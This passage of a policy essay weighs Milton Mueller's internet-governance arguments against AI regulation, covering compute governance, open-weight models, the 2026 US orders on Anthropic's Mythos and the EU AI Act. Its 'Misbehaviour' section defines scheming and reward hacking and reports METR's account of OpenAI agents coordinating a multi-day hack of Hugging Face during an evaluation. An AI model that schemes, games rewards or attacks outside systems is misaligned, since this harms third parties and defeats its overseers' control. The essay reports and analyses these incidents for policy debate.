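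Mueller's trust in contracts goes back to the 1997 framework for electronic commerce, but his trust in sector regulators is harder to reconcile with his earlier work. Drug and aviation regulators are agencies of territorial states. He wanted a new transnational body for domain names because he thought such states were badly suited to governing a global network, and he says AI is built on that same network. One possible answer is that a hospital or power grid is in one country even when its software comes from another, but this works less well for an online service with users everywhere. Mueller has not given up on non-state rules for AI. The Institute for Humane Studies' *Governing AI in a Free Society* describes a workshop held with him that followed an earlier one on "spontaneous and emergent order" in the field.

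### The separate premise that AGI is a myth

Sector regulators would be little help if AI itself threatened humanity. Mueller rejects that possibility in an article for the Journal of Cyber Policy, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in December of that year. He had made the argument in an earlier paper, and the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) lists the three fallacies that he finds in predictions of doom:

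- **Generality:** the belief that a machine could have a general intelligence like that of humans.
- **Anthropomorphism:** the belief that machines have human-like goals and desires, including a motive to preserve themselves.
- **Omnipotence:** the belief that superior calculating power would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

The scenario Mueller attacks depends on all three beliefs: that the machine could do almost anything, that it would have aims of its own, and that it could overcome everyone who resisted. He can therefore refute it by disproving any one of them. Lesser dangers are harder for him to dismiss, because a machine could do enormous damage without human-like desires or unlimited power.

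Only his point about omnipotence has much to do with his internet work. He learned from ICANN's history that controlling a critical technology is not enough to govern, since ICANN also needed contracts, a community that accepted it and the consent of the US government. He therefore has reason to doubt that intelligence alone brings power. The other two points are about machines and minds, and a theory of institutions has no bearing on those.

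Mueller thinks the myth matters because it makes extreme controls seem reasonable. Attendees at the 2024 workshop agreed that governments should stop using the threat of extinction to justify policy on machine learning, though there were about 30 of them and his own Project ran the event. Strait accepted that an autonomous AGI is a myth, but showed that the concept still has practical effects. For example, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI used the term in a way that might have let OpenAI withhold technology from Microsoft once OpenAI had built an AGI.

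If Mueller is wrong and a dangerous AGI is possible, only some of his five steps would hold. AI would still be made of chips, data, networks and software, and it would still have no equivalent of the DNS root, but some of the problems it raises would be unfamiliar.

Mueller's prediction that states would defect depends on what their leaders believe. If they all thought building AGI would probably kill them too, each would prefer a mutual pause to building it alone. A pause would then be a Nash equilibrium, because no state would gain by abandoning it while the others kept to it. Each state would still need to be confident that its rivals saw the danger in the same way, and a single government that doubted this could wreck the agreement. Mueller's point about trust therefore still holds, but his point about incentives is much weaker.

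Enforcement would still require surveillance, perhaps a great deal of it, but people might reasonably accept that to avoid extinction. Governing AI use by use would fail against this danger, because liability makes somebody pay only after the harm is done, and no sector regulator is responsible for a machine that acts in every sector at once. The use-by-use approach would still be a sensible way to deal with medical software and power grids.

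### Scepticism in 2024 and boldness in 2025

In the 2024 keynote, Mueller called it "truly laughable" to imagine all the interests in AI agreeing on one institution. Yet in the conclusion of *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), he hopes people might approach the problems of AI with "a more confident vision of human-technical possibilities, as happened in 1998". According to Georgia Tech, he warns in the book against assuming that state control is best, because nations often turn technologies into weapons or put surveillance ahead of the public good. He suggests exploring industry self-regulation or new transnational arrangements instead.

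Mueller probably did not change his mind, since he said in the keynote that he had just finished the book. The two statements are also consistent. In the keynote he was mocking the idea of a single global regime for AI, proposed by bodies with no leverage, whereas in the book he defends the general idea that people can invent institutions outside the state.

Mueller still hopes for more than he thinks is feasible. ICANN began with a single list to manage and an American government that had promised to step back. In the keynote, he says AI offers no such opening. He told Hendrix that it is essential to keep believing in new institutions because the only alternative is a power struggle among Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. His answer explains why he wants these institutions but not how anyone would persuade rivals to join them.

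Mueller said in the keynote that some voluntary standards achieve universal compliance because of network effects. By that reasoning, a non-state body might succeed in setting AI standards where incompatibility hurts everybody, such as a common way for programs from different companies to identify themselves to one another. It would have much less chance of limiting how powerful those programs become, because a company that ignored the limit would lose nothing by being different.

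## Where critics disagree and what the evidence shows

Critics challenge Mueller on three points: whether AI has a control point, whether it is only more computing, and whether states can govern it.

### Does AI have a control point?

Compute governance is the most developed answer to Mueller's question about where anyone would find leverage over AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the three technical ingredients of an AI model: data, algorithms and computing power. People can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models, so a regulator has little hope of withholding them. Chips are easier to withhold because they are physical objects that somebody has to make and deliver.

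Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make chips a good place to intervene. Large projects are detectable, because they need thousands of specialized chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* puts the number for advanced systems at tens of thousands, too many to buy or use "inconspicuously". Chips are also excludable, since a seller can refuse a buyer, and quantifiable, since inspectors can count them and measure their use. Finally, a handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the making of the machines that print the finest circuits.

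A government could use these properties to make cloud companies report large training runs, or to join an international register of chips. More intrusive options include limiting how many chips can be linked together and requiring several parties to approve a risky run. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable.

Control over chips would differ from control over the DNS root. A registry needs its entry in the root every day, so ICANN's leverage lasts. A chip maker has leverage until the sale, and would keep it afterwards only if the hardware accepted remote commands, which is another of the paper's options. A rival chip maker is also in a better position than a rival root operator, because a chip works however few people buy it. Greater use of this control may therefore weaken it, since countries that cannot buy chips have good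 reason to make their own. The Internet Governance Project noted in October 2025 that China was trying to become self-sufficient.

Heim made the case for compute governance at the Internet Governance Project's 2024 workshop. The Project replied in its unsigned summary that he was assuming AI becomes more dangerous as computing power increases. It called this a "malevolent version of Moore's law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The Project added that computing power had grown exponentially for more than 50 years, and that until recently everyone had thought that was good.

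This reply addresses whether anyone should control chips but leaves open whether anyone could. It also conflates the general growth of computing with the amount of computing power that one company concentrates on a single model. We can learn little about that amount from decades of faster office computers. But the Project was right to question computing power as a measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues accept that a narrow model could be dangerous with little computing power, and that better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given ability. A legal threshold based on computing power would miss such a narrow model and need regular revision.

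Mueller's fear that inspectors would have to watch all computing is easier to answer. Sastry and colleagues, who share his concern about privacy and concentrated power, would exempt small-scale AI and all non-AI computing. They would control chips only where waiting for harm is unacceptable. Mueller could still reply that a government with a register of large data centres might later extend it to smaller ones.

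Mueller's best evidence is the spread of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. If a company trained a model on 20,000 chips and published it, a chip register would reveal the training but not the thousands of copies that people then ran on rented servers. American law is another obstacle. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only "a narrow path" to regulating such models.

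Running a model also takes chips, so anyone who wanted to run a vast number of copies at once would still need a large data centre. Control over chips can reveal and delay efforts to build the most capable models, but it can't stop those models from spreading once they are published. The value of this control depends on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Governments would have time to prepare if that took several years, but very little if it took a few months.

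### Is AI only more computing?

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case that advanced AI is new. It argues that nobody fully knows what a model can do when it is released. Developers of large language models were surprised by how well the models wrote code, and a model's abilities can change again when other companies train it further. The paper adds that AI is both general and dangerous. Software that predicts protein shapes helps discover drugs but could also help develop biological weapons. By contrast, electricity was general but posed no immediate threat to national security, and nuclear energy was dangerous but had few uses.

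These critics leave computing out of their comparison, though it would undermine the contrast they draw. Computers have always been general-purpose machines, and the US government once classified encryption as a weapon. The critics' point about unpredictability is harder for Mueller to answer. When ordinary software fails, an engineer can usually trace the fault to instructions somebody wrote, but developers can't explain a large model's behaviour that way.

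#### Misbehaviour

Mueller said in 2025 that neither "scheming" nor "reward hacking" had appeared in AI systems that customers use. An AI system is scheming when it hides that it is pursuing an aim its developers did not intend, and reward hacking when it gets a high score by a method that defeats the purpose of the task.

METR, which assesses AI models independently of the companies that make them, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident arose during an evaluation. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

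The Hugging Face incident does not strictly contradict Mueller's claim, because it happened during an evaluation, not in a production system. But that distinction is not very reassuring when the victim is an outside company. The incident also weakens his wider argument that fears about AI rest on imagining machines with human desires. An agent can do harm without such desires if its training rewarded high scores and it finds a harmful way to get one.

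Mueller could answer that this is a computer security problem, which network operators have dealt with before. They contained the Conficker worm without a new law on self-spreading software. Many of the remedies would be the same, such as isolating machines and fixing the flaws that let an attacker in. However, Conficker's programmers wrote the instructions it followed, whereas an AI agent's developers may learn what method it chose only after it has acted.

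METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. These records would help resolve the dispute more than further argument would, because they could show whether the behaviour also occurs in ordinary use and whether ordinary security measures stop it.

#### Diminishing returns

Mueller claimed in an October 2025 article for the Internet Governance Project that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were "seeing diminishing returns" from their investments in newer models. If he meant that each new model was improving less than the last, his claim is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Anthropic announced in April that its new Mythos model had breakthrough abilities in cybersecurity,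 which prompted an executive order in June. Even the Project conceded that month that the ability of Anthropic's Claude to find software vulnerabilities poses "real cybersecurity risks". This evidence covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't measure the models' overall progress.

Mueller's financial claims may be easier to defend, because a company can build much better models and still lose a lot of money on them. His article cited a projection that OpenAI's losses from 2023 to 2028 could reach $44 billion, and an MIT study in which 95% of organizations got no return on their generative AI spending. He predicted a bust that would probably unfold over four or five years, so it is too early to tell whether he was right. Even a severe bust would not prove that AI is ordinary software. Mueller compares the boom to the dot-com bubble, and he calls the internet "revolutionary and transformative"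 although many of its early companies were worth far less than investors paid.

The pace of AI progress would be a problem for Mueller's view even if AI were only computing. ICANN took more than a decade to become stable, and a new transnational body for AI could take as long. Liability lawsuits are also slow. Rapid change therefore favours institutions that already have staff and legal powers. Most of these are state bodies, including the sector regulators Mueller wants to rely on.

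### Can states govern AI, and to what end?

AI companies have offices, employees and data centres, and a government can give orders to companies on its territory. The United States tested how far this power goes in June 2026.

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed several departments, one acting through the National Security Agency, to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. A model above a certain threshold would become a "covered frontier model", and its developer could give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The scheme was voluntary, and J. Benton Heath pointed out in Just Security that the administration would have needed authority from Congress to make it compulsory.

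Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check each user's nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and said it undercut global safety and governance.

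On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. In a Center for American Progress analysis, Adam Conner argues that these steps add up to a licensing regime, although no single one of them created it. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

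#### Support for the warning about national security

These events support Mueller's fear that governments would treat AI as a weapon. The Internet Governance Project had objected to any prior review of information technology by a government's "national security apparatus". The order gave part of that job to the NSA, whose surveillance Snowden disclosed. S&P Global (2026) reported that Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler said other agencies had not reviewed the controls on Anthropic and did not have to.

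Conner has further reasons for distrust. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether the company was a "supply chain risk". He warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a model that competes with a company his family has invested in. He does not allege that either has happened. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler defended the restrictions as a response to real security concerns and a step towards objective standards for the whole government. That defence would be more convincing if the government published the standards.

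#### The challenge to his doubts about territorial control

The same events show that a state can have more power over AI than Mueller's theory suggests. The US government took two of the world's most advanced models out of use everywhere within about a day by sending one letter. Mueller was looking for an equivalent of the DNS root, a single point that governed the whole field, but the June order had to affect only one American company's servers.

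It also illustrated his "jurisdictional paradox". The government tried to cut off only foreign users, but Anthropic could not do that without cutting off Americans too. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the shutdown hurt the people defending computer systems and angered Europeans, while Chinese competitors gained ground. The order could not reach those competitors or any open-weight model already in circulation.

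The European Union has a different kind of territorial power. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. As with Europe's data protection law, a company that wants European customers must follow European rules, which gives the EU the partial control that Mueller's theory allows. The investigations will show more clearly than the text of the law how much control the EU has.

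It is easier to show that territorial control exists than that it does any good. To judge the American order, we would need to know whether it prevented any attacks and how many of Anthropic's customers moved to models that the US government can't switch off.

#### Old law or new law

The June order is also awkward for Mueller because he prefers existing law to new laws on AI, and the Commerce Department used export controls, an old body of law that applies to many technologies. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority "plausible", but an essay in the Harvard Law Review called the export rules a strained fit. A company can break the rules inside the United States by releasing controlled technology to a foreigner, but a customer of a hosted model receives only its answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. A Biden-era regulation would have created a category for model weights,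 but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

Officials therefore had wide discretion partly because no law dealt with the situation directly. Conner concludes that Congress should pass a law that would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and allow companies to challenge the restriction in court. Congress might also be able to overrule the restriction. Mueller generally sees AI-specific law as an addition to state power, but this law would also limit a power that the executive branch already uses. The choice between the two views depends on whether Congress would constrain the president or merely legalize what he was already doing.

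#### Other lessons from internet governance

Other veterans of internet governance have taken different lessons from it. In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, Komaitis (2023) argues that AI rule-making should involve everyone with a stake in it, because neither states nor companies can answer all the questions alone. Komaitis also argues that it should include poorer countries from the beginning, which internet governance didn't do well enough to prevent a digital divide, and that civil society needs to take part because it has balanced companies' commercial interests against states' political ambitions.

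This advice is about who should participate, but Mueller would also want to know what the participants could decide. ICANN's participants could make decisions that mattered because registries depended on the DNS root. If an AI forum had no leverage over developers, civil society groups that joined it could express their views but would have little power.

Charles Mok, who defended ICANN's record against Bekele, agrees with Mueller that ICANN is not a model for AI. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he attributes its creation to a rare combination of circumstances, including a government that wanted to give the job away. He also argues that a shared institution for AI would lack ICANN's source of income. Companies can charge for domain names because each one has to be unique, and part of that income pays for ICANN and for wide participation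 in its work. He also thinks countries want different things from the two technologies. People once hoped for "one world, one Internet", but many governments now want their own AI to protect their autonomy, languages and cultures.

Mok would still keep ICANN's principles that decisions should come from the bottom up and that big technology companies and governments should share power with others. He admits he does not know how to achieve this for AI. The same difficulty applies to the new institutions Mueller hopes for.

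Cameron Kerry and colleagues are more optimistic. Like Mueller, they oppose a single global regulator, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They want a network of overlapping bodies, so that if one fails, another can do its work. Kerry took part in the reform of ICANN, first as a US official and then as a lawyer, and his group sees it as proof that self-organized governance can last. They would give governments a larger role than ICANN does, because AI raises many more questions of public policy.

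The internet's many routes work together only because they share a protocol. AI regulators have nothing comparable, which is the weakness in this plan. At the 2024 Georgia Tech workshop, Karine Perset, head of the OECD's AI division, described an uncoordinated spread of laws, codes and programmes. Overlapping bodies may let countries learn from each other's experiments, but they may also leave companies with contradictory rules.

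The UN hopes to bring some order to these efforts. It scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the yearly forum that grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society. *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026) praises the earlier summit for including civil society and for not pursuing a global treaty, but criticizes its few tangible results and weak accountability. The paper calls for the new dialogue to obtain ambitious commitments and track whether participants keep them.

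Those two judgements are in tension, because the summit's lack of binding rules helps explain its lack of results. Publicity can sometimes make a government or company keep its promises, but the pause debate suggests that it would have little effect where breaking a promise brings a military or commercial advantage. The dialogue is more likely to help with tasks such as training officials in poorer countries or supporting more languages in AI models, where participants gain less by breaking their promises. Its second session, in New York in May 2027, will be an early chance to see whether anyone has made commitments that others can check.
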